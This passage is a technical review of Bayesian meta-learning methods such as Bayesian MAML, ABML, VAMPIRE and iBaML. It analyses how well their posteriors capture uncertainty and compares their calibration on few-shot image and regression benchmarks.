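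The leader's target is the posterior given the support and query sets, which is narrower than the posterior given the support set alone. Kim and colleagues mention that one could leave out the query set in theory, but they include it to speed up convergence. This choice biases the uncertainty downwards. Suppose every leader represented its target perfectly. Across tasks with the same support set, the leaders' centres would differ because the query labels differ, but their spread would stay the same. The chaser does not have access to the query labels, so it minimises the squared distance by placing each particle at the average position of the corresponding leader particle across these tasks. It therefore reproduces the leaders' spread but not the variation between their centres.

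In the two-weight problem with support input (1, 1) and query input (1, −1), the support set leaves a variance of 1 along the difference of the weights, and the query example reduces it to 1/9. A chaser trained to the optimum would also have a variance of 1/9 in that direction, so the variance of its predicted mean at (1, −1) would be 0.22 instead of the correct value of 2.

### What a few particles can represent

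Particles have an advantage when the posterior has several peaks, since five particles can cover three peaks at once. They represent each peak's probability only coarsely, though, because each particle carries a fifth of the total probability.

The particles do much worse at representing the width of a single peak. In the simplest case, two particles approximate a one-dimensional standard Gaussian posterior. By symmetry they settle at a and −a, where the pull towards the peak balances the repulsion between them. Setting the update to zero gives k(1 + 2/h) = 1, where k is the kernel value between the two particles and h is the bandwidth. A common rule sets h to the squared median distance between particles, here 4a². Then k = e<sup>−1/2</sup> = 0.61 and a = 0.88, so the variance of the two particles is 0.77, against a true value of 1.

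The same calculation works for M equally spaced particles in D dimensions, as long as D is at least M − 1. Their variances sum to 0.77(M − 1) across all dimensions, while the true total is D. In their image experiment, Kim and colleagues gave each particle its own final layer, with 1,285 weights and biases, and shared the layers below among all particles. Five particles would have a total variance of 3.1 instead of the true 1,285. Each would lie about 1.8 from the peak, while a typical draw from this posterior lies about 36 away.

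The small number of particles explains only part of this. Five independent random draws would also lie in a four-dimensional slice of the weight space, but their predictions for any query would have the correct variance on average. SVGD's particles are too close together because the force between them is too weak. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, traced this weakness to the number of dimensions, D. When the particles follow a Gaussian, their bound on the repulsive force shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, while the pull towards the peak stays about the same at the start of a run. SVGD found the right mean in tests on a standard Gaussian with 50, 100 and 200 particles, but it underestimated the variance, and the error grew with the dimension.

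Later work confirmed this variance collapse. *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) attributes it partly to a bias from the deterministic updates. For Gaussian targets, the paper accurately predicts the collapsed variance when the number of particles and the dimension grow together. In the experiments of *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024), 200 particles in 50 dimensions severely underestimated the spread of the components in a mixture of Gaussians. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) reports the same collapse for 20 particles on a Gaussian and recommends giving each particle its own adjustable distribution, so that fewer particles are needed. A single particle with a Gaussian around it then recovers a Gaussian target exactly.

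These results describe SVGD after many steps. Bayesian MAML takes only one or a few, so the spread of its particles depends mostly on their learned starting positions, which are the same for every task. That spread could be larger or smaller than the collapsed value. The shared layers add nothing to the spread, because every particle uses the same ones.

### What the 2018 experiments measured

Kim and colleagues compared Bayesian MAML with an ensemble of independently adapted MAML models of the same size. This is a better control than a single MAML model, because averaging several networks often improves predictions even without Bayesian inference.

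The regression tasks in the Bayesian MAML paper were sine waves whose frequency also varied, between 0.5 and 2, with 5 or 10 support points and only 100 or 1,000 training tasks. MAML and the ensemble both overfitted badly when data were scarce. Bayesian MAML had lower mean squared error in every setting, and adding particles tended to reduce it further. This shows that the method resists overfitting, but squared error depends only on the average of the particles' predictions, so it does not test their spread.

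With both 5 and 10 particles, Bayesian MAML was more accurate than the ensemble on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet. Both methods did slightly worse with 10 particles than with 5, although more particles should have helped if they were approximating a posterior. Kim and colleagues suspect that SVGD is unstable, for instance because it is sensitive to the kernel, and they found a similar pattern with the code from SVGD's inventors. When they cut the number of training tasks from 800,000 to 10,000, the ensemble overfitted but Bayesian MAML still performed well.

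The active-learning test used 5 particles and a pool of 20 unlabelled images per task. Each step added the label of the image with the highest predictive entropy, which includes label noise as well as disagreement between particles. Bayesian MAML outperformed the ensemble, and its lead grew as labels accumulated. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the particles approximate the posterior reasonably well. But the procedure continues until the pool is empty, when every method has the same 25 labelled images. A lead that keeps growing towards the end is more likely to come from learning better from the same labels than from choosing better ones.

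The last experiments trained simulated robots to run in a given direction or at a given speed, with 1, 5 or 10 particles. Bayesian MAML usually earned more reward than independent copies of MAML, most clearly on the direction tasks, although more particles did not always help. Better uncertainty estimates would be valuable in reinforcement learning, since de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, found that meta-learners with point estimates are overconfident there. Across their experiments, Kim and colleagues measured reward, accuracy and squared error but not calibration, which others measured in later comparisons.

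### A theorem about risk

In 2022 there was also a mathematical argument for Bayesian versions of MAML. Chen and Chen (2022), in *Is Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta Learning Better than Model-Agnostic Meta Learning, Provably?*, proved that Bayesian MAML has a lower meta-test risk, meaning a lower expected loss on new tasks, than MAML with one gradient step. Their "Bayesian MAML" is a general scheme without particles or a chaser loss. It computes the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights θ<sub>0</sub>. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

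- Every task is a linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1.
- The inputs are bounded, and their covariance matrix has no eigenvalue near zero in any task, so every direction of weight space affects the labels.
- The true task weights are independent of the inputs and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
- The Bayesian method uses the exact posterior, which is Gaussian in this model.
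- The number of examples available for adapting to a new task goes to infinity.

Chen and Chen split the risk into the loss that remains with the best possible starting weights and the extra loss from estimating those weights with a limited number of training tasks. They show that, for any step size MAML uses, the first loss is lower for the Bayesian method than for MAML if γ, the strength of the prior per support example, is small enough.

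A one-weight example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the task weights have variance 1 around a common centre, and the inputs have variance 0.5 in half of the tasks and 2 in the other half. MAML must use the same step size for all tasks, and its best loss is 0.14 above the noise level. The Bayesian method's loss is only 0.005 above the noise level with γ = 0.1 and equal numbers of support and query examples. This excess goes to zero as γ does, because the fit is perfect with unlimited data and no prior.

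A method can have this advantage without estimating uncertainty. Implicit MAML, which fits the support set fully under a penalty for moving away from θ<sub>0</sub>, returns a point estimate, and its excess in the same example is 0.009. Chen and Chen prove in their appendix that implicit MAML beats MAML for the same range of γ. MAML does worse here because it cannot fit the support set completely in a single step. The Bayesian method still beats implicit MAML because the score treats the query labels jointly, so each label helps to predict the next.

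With few examples, the small γ that the theorem calls for can be harmful. If five support examples have inputs with mean square 1 and the task weights have variance 0.1, dropping the prior gives an excess error of 0.2 because the model fits the noise. Not adapting gives 0.1, and the best prior gives 0.067. MAML with a well-tuned step size also reaches 0.067 in this case, as the equivalence between early stopping and a Gaussian prior implies.

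Chen and Chen first derive upper bounds on the loss from having a limited number of training tasks, but these bounds cannot rank the methods with certainty. They then also assume that all inputs are standard Gaussian and that task weights vary equally in all directions. Under these assumptions, the loss for both methods falls in proportion to 1/T for T training tasks, with a leading constant that depends on the ratio of the number of weights to the number of examples per task. When this ratio is one and both methods use their best settings, the constant is 2 for MAML and 1 for the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method therefore needs fewer tasks to learn good starting weights, which agrees with its resistance to overfitting in the 2018 experiments.

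Their simulations support a limited version of the claim. In linear regression, the Bayesian method performed best when it had enough tasks or data and a suitable γ. On the sine waves of Kim and colleagues, it reached the lowest test error, but its lead shrank as the amount of data increased. The survey *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) summarises the theorem as a provably lower risk under some regularity assumptions, but omits the assumption of unlimited adaptation data.

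The theorem also has no bearing on calibration, for two reasons. First, with unlimited examples the posterior over a task's weights shrinks to a point, so hardly any parameter uncertainty is left to estimate. Second, Chen and Chen compute the risk from only part of the NLL of the query labels. They keep the term for squared error relative to the predicted variance and drop the term that grows with the predicted variance. This makes no difference in the limit, where the dropped term becomes negligible per query example. At few-shot sizes the term is not negligible, and without it a method could lower its risk by overstating its uncertainty.

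## Learning a Gaussian prior over weights: amortised Bayesian meta-learning and VAMPIRE

PLATIPUS treats a task's adapted weights as exact, and Bayesian MAML represents them with a few particles. Two other methods keep a Gaussian over every weight in the network and adapt its mean and variance to each task. *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (Ravi and Beatson, 2019) introduced ABML. In parallel, *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2019; conference version 2020) introduced VAMPIRE (Variational Agnostic Modelling that Performs Inference for Robust Estimation).

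In both methods, the shared parameters θ are a mean and a variance for each weight. They define a mean-field Gaussian prior and are also the starting point for adapting to a new task.

### The bound over all tasks

ABML extends a 2018 model by Ron Amit and Ron Meir that treats θ as unknown too, with a prior p(θ) of its own. For M tasks with data D<sub>1</sub>, …, D<sub>M</sub>, the variational lower bound is

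$$\log p(D_1,\dots,D_M)\ge\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{q_i(\phi)}\big[\log p(D_i\mid\phi)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi\mid\theta)\big)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

Each task contributes its own ELBO, and the last term penalises moving θ away from its prior. Amit and Meir stored a separate q<sub>i</sub> for every task, which is feasible for about ten training tasks and small networks. A few-shot learner can draw millions of tasks, so Ravi and Beatson compute each q<sub>i</sub> when they need it and then discard it.

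They also replace q(θ) with a single value θ*. They argue that because there are many more tasks than examples per task, the training data determine θ much better than they determine any φ. The bound over tasks then reduces to a sum of ELBOs plus log p(θ*), after dropping an infinite constant that arises because the KL divergence from a single point to a continuous density is infinite. Nguyen and colleagues object to this step, but VAMPIRE also learns a single value of θ, without a prior on it.

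For image benchmarks, the argument from the number of tasks is weaker than it seems because the tasks reuse the same classes. The 64 training classes of miniImageNet give 7.6 million different 5-way tasks, but if the prior has to describe how a new class may differ from known ones, the effective sample size is closer to 64.

### Bayes by Backprop from the learned prior

To adapt to a task, ABML starts with q equal to the prior and takes K gradient steps on the negative ELBO of the support set:

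$$\lambda^{(0)}=\theta,\qquad \lambda^{(k+1)}=\lambda^{(k)}-\alpha\nabla_\lambda\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{q_\lambda}\big[\log p(S\mid\phi)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\lambda(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi\mid\theta)\big)\Big).$$

Here λ holds the means and variances of q. The KL term has a formula, but the expectation over network weights does not. Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, estimates it by sampling:

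1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight and set the weight to its mean plus ε times its standard deviation.
2. Run the support set through this network and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate to the weights, and from there to the means and standard deviations.
4. Average the gradients over several draws, add the gradient of the KL term, and take a step.

Gradients estimated this way are noisy, and a learner that takes only a few steps cannot average the noise out. Ravi and Beatson found that reducing this noise was crucial. They draw separate or nearly separate weights for each example and copy the support set several times, which is practical because the set is small.

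The KL term pulls q towards the prior only from the second adaptation step on. At the first step q equals the prior, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero.

### Which data train the prior

VAMPIRE builds its task posterior with the same inner loop. The methods differ in the outer loop, which adjusts θ.

| | ABML | VAMPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loop | Support likelihood and KL term | Support likelihood and KL term |
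| Outer loss | Support and query likelihood, KL term, −log p(θ) | Query likelihood only |
| Posterior at test time | From the support set | From the support set |
| Inner steps on miniImageNet | 5 in training, 10 in testing | 5 |
| Step size on miniImageNet | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight samples (inner step, outer loss, test prediction) | 5, 2, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Weight on the inner KL term for images | Below 1, value not given | 0.1 |

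ABML's outer loss, before any reweighting of the KL term, is a valid bound on the probability of all the data in a task for any q. Ravi and Beatson first considered computing q from the support and query sets together, but using the support set alone gave better results at test time, when no query labels exist. The bound is tight only if q is the posterior given both the support and query labels, but q is computed without the query labels. The outer loss therefore pulls q towards a distribution as narrow as if the query labels had been used, which is the same bias as in the chaser loss of Bayesian MAML.

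The two-weight regression problem shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true prior variance is 1, the noise variance is known, and each of many tasks has a support example at (1, 1) and a query example at (1, −1). If the inner loop always finds the best mean-field Gaussian, a prior variance of 0.38 minimises ABML's outer loss. The mean-field ELBO gave 0.54 with the support example alone. With a prior variance of 0.38, the variance of the predicted mean at (1, −1) is 0.30, but the correct value is 2.

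VAMPIRE's outer loss starts from the predictive probability of the query labels:

$$\log p(Q\mid S,\theta)=\log\mathbb{E}_{p(\phi\mid S,\theta)}\big[p(Q\mid\phi)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\phi\mid S,\theta)}\big[\log p(Q\mid\phi)\big].$$

Nguyen and colleagues then replace the unknown posterior on the right side with q and maximise the result. The right side is then no longer a bound on log p(Q | S, θ), but it is still a bound on the log of the prediction averaged over q.

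A more serious consequence for uncertainty is that, for any support set, some single setting of the weights scores at least as well as any distribution, because the right side is an average over q of a quantity that depends on φ, and an average can never exceed the largest value being averaged. In the two-weight problem with a query at (1, −1), the exact posterior scores −8.7 on average and the point estimate scores −4.7. Taking the logarithm after averaging the probabilities, as VAMPIRE does when it predicts at test time, gives −1.8 for the exact posterior and still −4.7 for the point estimate, so the training objective ranks the two in the wrong order.

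VAMPIRE's posterior keeps some width only because the inner loop restricts q. From the second step on, a very narrow prior would keep the means from adapting. With a single inner step, nothing would stop the prior variance from going to zero, and VAMPIRE would become MAML. Rochussen and Fortuin avoid this problem by taking the logarithm after averaging, so posterior spread raises the score when it improves the prediction.

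### The amortisation gap

Mean-field Gaussians typically understate the variance of each weight even at their best. ABML and VAMPIRE may not reach that best, because they stop after a few steps. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the distance from the true posterior accordingly, where q* is the best member of the family and q<sub>K</sub> is what the shared procedure returns:

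$$\mathrm{KL}(q_K\|p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_K\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|p)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

The amortisation gap can be the larger of the two gaps. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both in generative image models, where one network outputs a posterior for each image. On handwritten digits (MNIST), each gap accounted for about half of the total. On the harder CIFAR images, the amortisation gap was much larger. The tutorial mentions refining the network's output with further optimisation as a partial remedy. ABML's inner loop resembles this, except that every task starts from the same point.

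We can follow the inner loop exactly in the two-weight problem. The table shows the case where the label is 1 and the prior is correct, using exact gradients for the means and log standard deviations, the parameters VAMPIRE adapts. The approximation gap is 0.51 nats in every row.

| Inner loop | Variance per weight | Variance of predicted mean, (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Amortisation gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
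| No steps (the prior) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.2 |
| 5 steps of 0.01 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 5 steps of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 10 steps of 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.43 | under 0.01 |
| Best mean-field Gaussian | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

The exact variances are 0.56 per weight, and 0.22 and 2 for the predicted mean. Five small steps leave q close to the prior, so its variances for the individual weights are too large. They are nearer the exact values than those of the best mean-field Gaussian, but only because stopping early inflates the variances and so partly cancels the mean-field approximation's underestimate. The means of q have moved only 38% of the way to their optimum.

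Down-weighting the KL term makes the posterior's width depend even more on when the inner loop stops. With a weight of 0.1, the best mean-field variance is 0.024, but five steps of size 0.01 still give 0.71, and ten steps of size 0.1 give 0.11. The number and size of the steps then affect the reported uncertainty more than the data or the objective do. On images, ABML trains with five steps and tests with ten, so the outer loop tunes the prior for a different posterior from the one that makes the predictions.

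These numbers don't transfer directly to a neural network, whose curvature differs greatly from weight to weight. With the same step size, some variances will converge and others will hardly move. Meta-training can also adjust θ so that a few steps do better, but θ is both the prior and the starting point, so this changes the model as well as the inference. Ravi and Beatson report that using the same values for both did not seem to hurt performance, but we can't tell from this whether it hurt the posterior. Rochussen and Fortuin use separate parameters for the prior and for inference.

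Neither paper compares its posteriors with a reference, such as a long sampling run under the learned prior. The amortisation gap is easy to measure without a reference, by continuing the inner loop on test tasks until the ELBO stops rising and recording how far it rose and how the predictions changed. Neither paper reports this test. If the predictions got worse, the KL weight would be the likely cause, because a posterior that predicts well only when the optimisation stops early does not approximate the posterior of the stated model.

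Ravi and Beatson say they had to down-weight the KL term to perform better on images, and *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025), a version of ABML for language models, has a similar setting for that term. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) takes the success of sharpened ("cold") posteriors as a sign that the plain ELBO does not give well-calibrated predictions.

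### The wheel bandit

Ravi and Beatson put uncertainty to use in a contextual bandit, a problem where a learner repeatedly sees a situation, picks one of several actions ("arms") and receives a reward. In the wheel bandit, the situation is a point in a disc of radius 1 and there are five arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. The other arms give about 1.0, except in the ring outside radius δ, where one of them gives about 50 in each quadrant. A large δ makes the ring thin and hard to find.

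ABML and MAML trained beforehand on randomly generated wheels with δ between 0 and 1, using 512 support and 50 query examples per wheel. At test time, ABML used Thompson sampling. It drew one network from the posterior, chose the arm for which that network predicted the highest reward, and updated the posterior with the reward. MAML always chose the arm with the highest predicted reward. The scores are cumulative regret (the reward lost compared with perfect play) as a percentage of the regret from picking arms at random, averaged over 50 trials.

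The last row gives the expected score of a rule that always picks the high-reward arm of the current quadrant and never learns δ. This figure is not from the paper, but follows from the rewards above if the points are spread evenly over the disc.

| | δ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, 80,000 rounds | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 2.10 | 9.81 |
| ABML, 80,000 rounds | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 4.66 |
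| MAML, 2,000 rounds | 1.79 | 2.10 | 6.08 | 16.80 | 55.53 |
| ABML, 2,000 rounds | 1.36 | 1.59 | 3.51 | 7.21 | 35.04 |
| Fixed rule, any number of rounds | 0.17 | 0.49 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 21 |

ABML beats MAML everywhere except at δ = 0.5 in the long run, by margins well above the standard errors. It also beats NeuralLinear, a strong method without pre-training, whose long-run regret at δ = 0.99 is 49.63. However, ABML and MAML differ in both the model and the rule for choosing arms, so MAML with occasional random choices would have been a useful control.

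The fixed rule does better than ABML at every δ over 2,000 rounds, using only what pre-training teaches about which arm belongs to which quadrant. It works because trying the quadrant's arm without getting the reward of 50 loses only 0.2, while missing that reward loses about 49. A posterior that is much too wide therefore adds little regret on this problem, so low regret is weak evidence that the width is right. Only δ varies between wheels, so one could have computed an exact posterior over δ on a grid and compared ABML's exploration with it.

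### Calibration on images

Ravi and Beatson tested 1-shot classification on miniImageNet (5-way) and CIFAR-100 (5-way and 10-way), using 1,000 test tasks with 15 query images per class. In all three settings, they found ABML better calibrated than their own versions of MAML and PLATIPUS, by both ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE), the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst confidence bin.

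On miniImageNet, ABML was less accurate (45.0 ± 0.6%) than MAML (47.0 ± 0.6%) and PLATIPUS (47.8 ± 0.6%). It also trailed MAML by 2.1 points on 5-way CIFAR-100, which is outside the error margins, and by 0.5 points on the 10-way version, which is within them. These tests were transductive, meaning that the prediction for one query image depends on the other query images in the task, so the calibration figures may not hold when images arrive one at a time.

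Their other test used images from classes that were not in the task. A good model should be unsure about these images, and ABML gave confident predictions on them less often than MAML or PLATIPUS. But a model that is unsure about everything would do best on this test. To show that ABML recognises unfamiliar images, one would need to compare its entropy on them with its entropy on ordinary query images.

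Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger calibration test on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, with one task for each of the 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 test classes. They retrained every method with the same network and number of gradient updates, but kept the method-specific settings from the original papers. Bayesian MAML used 8 particles because of memory limits, and the other Bayesian methods used 10 samples. The accuracies come from a separate table that mostly repeats the original papers' results.

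| Method | Accuracy, 1-shot | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.70 ± 1.84% | 0.041 ± 0.005 | 0.124 |
| PLATIPUS | 50.13 ± 1.86% | 0.032 ± 0.005 | 0.108 |
| Bayesian MAML | 49.17 ± 0.87% | 0.025 ± 0.006 | 0.092 |
| ABML | 45.00 ± 0.60% | 0.026 ± 0.003 | 0.058 |
| VAMPIRE | 51.54 ± 0.74% | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.038 |

VAMPIRE has the lowest ECE, and its interval does not overlap any other. The intervals of PLATIPUS, Bayesian MAML and ABML overlap one another, so their order is uncertain. ABML has the lowest accuracy in the table, but its ECE is lower than MAML's and its MCE is second-best. VAMPIRE also has the highest accuracy, but its margin over PLATIPUS is 1.4 points with an uncertainty of about 2. At 5 shots, VAMPIRE's accuracy of 64.31 ± 0.74% is level with Bayesian MAML's and within the error margins of MAML's.

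The intervals for ECE are narrow because there are 15,504 test tasks, but these tasks all draw on the same 20 classes, each of which appears in a quarter of them. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues chose VAMPIRE's KL weight for this setup, while the other methods kept settings chosen for other setups.

Reported results for ABML vary widely. *Gradient-EM Bayesian Meta-learning* (2020) lists errors of 0.0124 and 0.0257 for ABML on the same benchmark, apparently ECE and MCE, alongside the same accuracy that Ravi and Beatson published. Both errors are about twice as large in the rerun by Nguyen and colleagues, a gap as large as the differences between most of the methods in the table. Reported accuracy also varies. *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2023) gives ABML a 1-shot accuracy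 of 37.65%, seven points below the original result.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ABML does worse because its outer loss includes the support set, which may cause overfitting, and because it uses a point estimate for θ. They could have tested the first explanation by training VAMPIRE with the support set added to its outer loss, but did not.

The VAMPIRE paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art calibration on three benchmarks, including Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets) and tieredImageNet (a larger set of 608 image classes), but the paper reports only accuracy for those two. On Omniglot, VAMPIRE's accuracy was mostly close to MAML's. In the 20-way 1-shot test, it beat MAML by 2.2 points when the test alphabets were new, and trailed MAML's published result by 2.6 points on a random split of the characters. On 1-shot tieredImageNet, it reached 69.87 ± 0.29%, the best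 of the methods listed, but it used features from a large pretrained network, and some of the other methods did not.

### Calibration on curves

Nguyen and colleagues also reused the mixture of sine waves and straight lines from the PLATIPUS paper, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 and 1,000 test tasks. A regression model is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the labels fall below its predicted p-quantile. VAMPIRE was better calibrated than Bayesian MAML and ABML, and about as well calibrated as PLATIPUS. Nguyen and colleagues trained Bayesian MAML without its chaser loss and ABML without its prior on θ, and note that Bayesian MAML might improve with that loss and more particles.

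Mean squared error gives a different order. Bayesian MAML had 1.12, PLATIPUS 1.86, MAML 1.96, VAMPIRE 2.24 and ABML 2.32. For the Bayesian methods, though, this is the average error of the individual sampled models, which equals the error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. More variance therefore worsens a method's score even when it reflects real uncertainty, so the ranking cannot show which method predicts best when its samples are averaged, as they normally would be.

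The inner loop in this experiment took five steps of size 0.001. With such small steps, the posterior may stay close to the prior unless the loss is steeply curved, so a well-calibrated uncertainty band might mostly reflect the learned prior. A grid over the two unknowns of each curve would have given a reference posterior, as in the earlier sine-wave experiments.

### Implicit gradients

One reason for stopping after a few steps is cost. The outer loop differentiates through the whole inner loop, so time and memory grow in proportion to K. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Bayesian Meta-Learning through Generalized Implicit Gradients*, remove this dependence with a method they call iBaML. It uses the fact that the best mean-field Gaussian satisfies two equations. For weight j, with prior mean μ<sub>j</sub> and variance s<sub>j</sub>, posterior mean m<sub>j</sub> and variance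 a<sub>j</sub>, and expected support loss ℓ,

$$m_j=\mu_j-s_j\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial m_j},\qquad \frac1{a_j}=\frac1{s_j}+2\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a_j}.$$

In the two-weight problem, the equation on the right gives 1/a = 1 + 4, so the variance is 0.2, as before. Differentiating both equations with respect to the prior shows how the optimum moves when the prior changes, regardless of the path the inner loop took to reach it. This leaves a large linear system, which iBaML solves approximately with a few conjugate-gradient steps. The earlier implicit version of MAML used the same approach, but its prior had one fixed variance for all weights, whereas iBaML learns a variance for each.

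The equations hold only at the optimum, so the method needs an inner loop that gets close to it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Bayesian linear regression, where they could compute the gradient at the exact mean-field optimum. The usual gradient through the inner loop was more accurate than the implicit gradient for up to K = 5 inner-loop steps, and less accurate beyond that. ABML and VAMPIRE train with five steps, so the usual gradient is a reasonable choice for them, though it is still some way from the gradient at the optimum.

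This comparison has a reference, but it is the mean-field optimum, not the true posterior. The paper's printed formula for the optimal variance also gives the data half the weight implied by the paper's optimality condition. If the code follows that formula, the reference is slightly wrong.

On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet with 1,000 test tasks, the gains were small:

| Method | Inner steps | NLL | Accuracy |
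|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 5 | 0.967 ± 0.017 | 63.1 ± 0.9% |
| ABML | 5 | 0.957 ± 0.016 | 62.8 ± 0.7% |
| iBaML | 5 | 0.965 ± 0.018 | 63.2 ± 0.7% |
| iBaML | 10 | 0.947 ± 0.017 | 64.0 ± 0.8% |
| iBaML | 15 | 0.943 ± 0.017 | 64.0 ± 0.7% |

All the intervals overlap. iBaML's NLL improves steadily from 5 to 15 steps, as expected if five steps leave an amortisation gap, but the improvement of 0.022 is within the noise. ABML's advantage of 0.010 over MAML is also within the noise, so the Gaussian over the weights made no measurable difference on a proper scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues also found that iBaML was the best calibrated of the methods they compared at 1 shot.

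## Calibration compared across few-shot image classifiers

The calibration test by Nguyen and colleagues covered only MAML and its Bayesian relatives. A wider comparison by Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, adds classifiers with no Bayesian component, as well as Gaussian processes, which put the posterior on functions instead of weights. It used the same four-layer convolutional network (Conv-4) for every method and scored each on 3,000 5-way 5-shot test tasks, with 25 labelled images in each support set. Three years later, *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Classification* reprinted these figures and added two results of its own, shown in the rows marked "scaled" below.

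The tasks come from three settings. The first is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 50 species used for testing. The second is miniImageNet, the benchmark used in the earlier sections. In the third, the classifier trains on miniImageNet and is tested on bird species.

| Method | Training objective | Accuracy, CUB | ECE, CUB | ECE, miniImageNet | ECE, miniImageNet to CUB |
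|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer | Ordinary classification | 68.4% | 0.187 | 0.368 | 0.275 |
| Baseline++ | Ordinary classification | 78.5% | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.315 |
| Relation Network | Squared error on query labels | 78.2% | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.234 |
| Matching Networks | Query log-likelihood | 75.1% | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Prototypical Networks | Query log-likelihood | 75.9% | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
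| Bayesian MAML | Query log-likelihood | 72.9% | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.048 |
| Bayesian MAML, chaser loss | Distance between particles | 71.2% | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.066 |
| Deep kernel transfer (GP) | Marginal likelihood | 77.7% | 0.187 | 0.287 | 0.236 |
| Logistic-softmax GP | Marginal likelihood | 74.6% | 0.371 | 0.277 | 0.220 |
| Logistic-softmax GP | Query log-likelihood | 78.1% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
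| One-vs-each GP | Marginal likelihood | 77.4% | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.049 |
| One-vs-each GP | Query log-likelihood | 79.1% | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Mean-field logistic-softmax GP, scaled | ELBO | 79.1% | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Mean-field logistic-softmax GP, scaled | Query log-likelihood | 77.0% | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

The methods in the first five rows are not Bayesian. Feature transfer trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new last layer to the support set, and Baseline++ does the same with a last layer based on cosine similarity. Matching Networks classify a query image by how close its features are to those of the support images, and Prototypical Networks use its distance to the average features of each class. Relation Network learns the function that compares query and support features.

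Bayesian MAML is not clearly better calibrated than the other classifiers. Matching Networks have a lower ECE in two of the three settings, and Prototypical Networks have the lowest unscaled ECE on the transfer task. The chaser loss improves Bayesian MAML on miniImageNet but makes it worse in the other two settings. Snell and Zemel adapted only the last layer of Bayesian MAML, with 20 particles, because the full method was slow. The calibration results don't include plain MAML, so we can't tell from them whether the particles improved on a point estimate.

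The training objective is a better predictor of calibration than whether the method is Bayesian. Every method that maximises the log-probability of the query labels has an ECE below 0.05 in all three settings, while five of the eight rows with another objective have an ECE of at least 0.187 in all three. This makes sense, since the log-probability is a proper scoring rule and the learner has not adapted to the query images in the training tasks. Such training directly penalises misplaced confidence, whether or not the method uses a posterior.

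### Temperature scaling

Much of the spread in the table would disappear after a one-parameter correction. A classifier usually computes a score z<sub>c</sub> for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number T first:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_{c'}e^{z_{c'}/T}}.$$

A T above one makes the classifier less confident, and a T below one makes it more confident. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on validation tasks and keep it fixed for testing.

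Suppose a query image gets a score of 1 for one class and 0 for the other four, so its softmax confidence is 0.40. If the classifier is right on 78% of such images, dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.38 raises the confidence to match that accuracy.

The large errors in the table are mostly of this kind. Baseline++ classifies 78.5% of CUB queries correctly, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.215 to its ECE of 0.421. If it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is only about 36%. A fitted temperature would have removed most of that gap, so its size is good evidence that Snell and Zemel did not scale the outputs, and they describe no such step.

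For the two rows from 2023, *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood* did tune a temperature on validation tasks before computing ECE, and it compared the results with the copied figures. Its drop in ECE on CUB, from 0.371 for the older logistic-softmax model to 0.005, therefore reflects both a change of model and a temperature correction that the older model never received. The same applies to its transfer result of 0.007, the lowest in that column.

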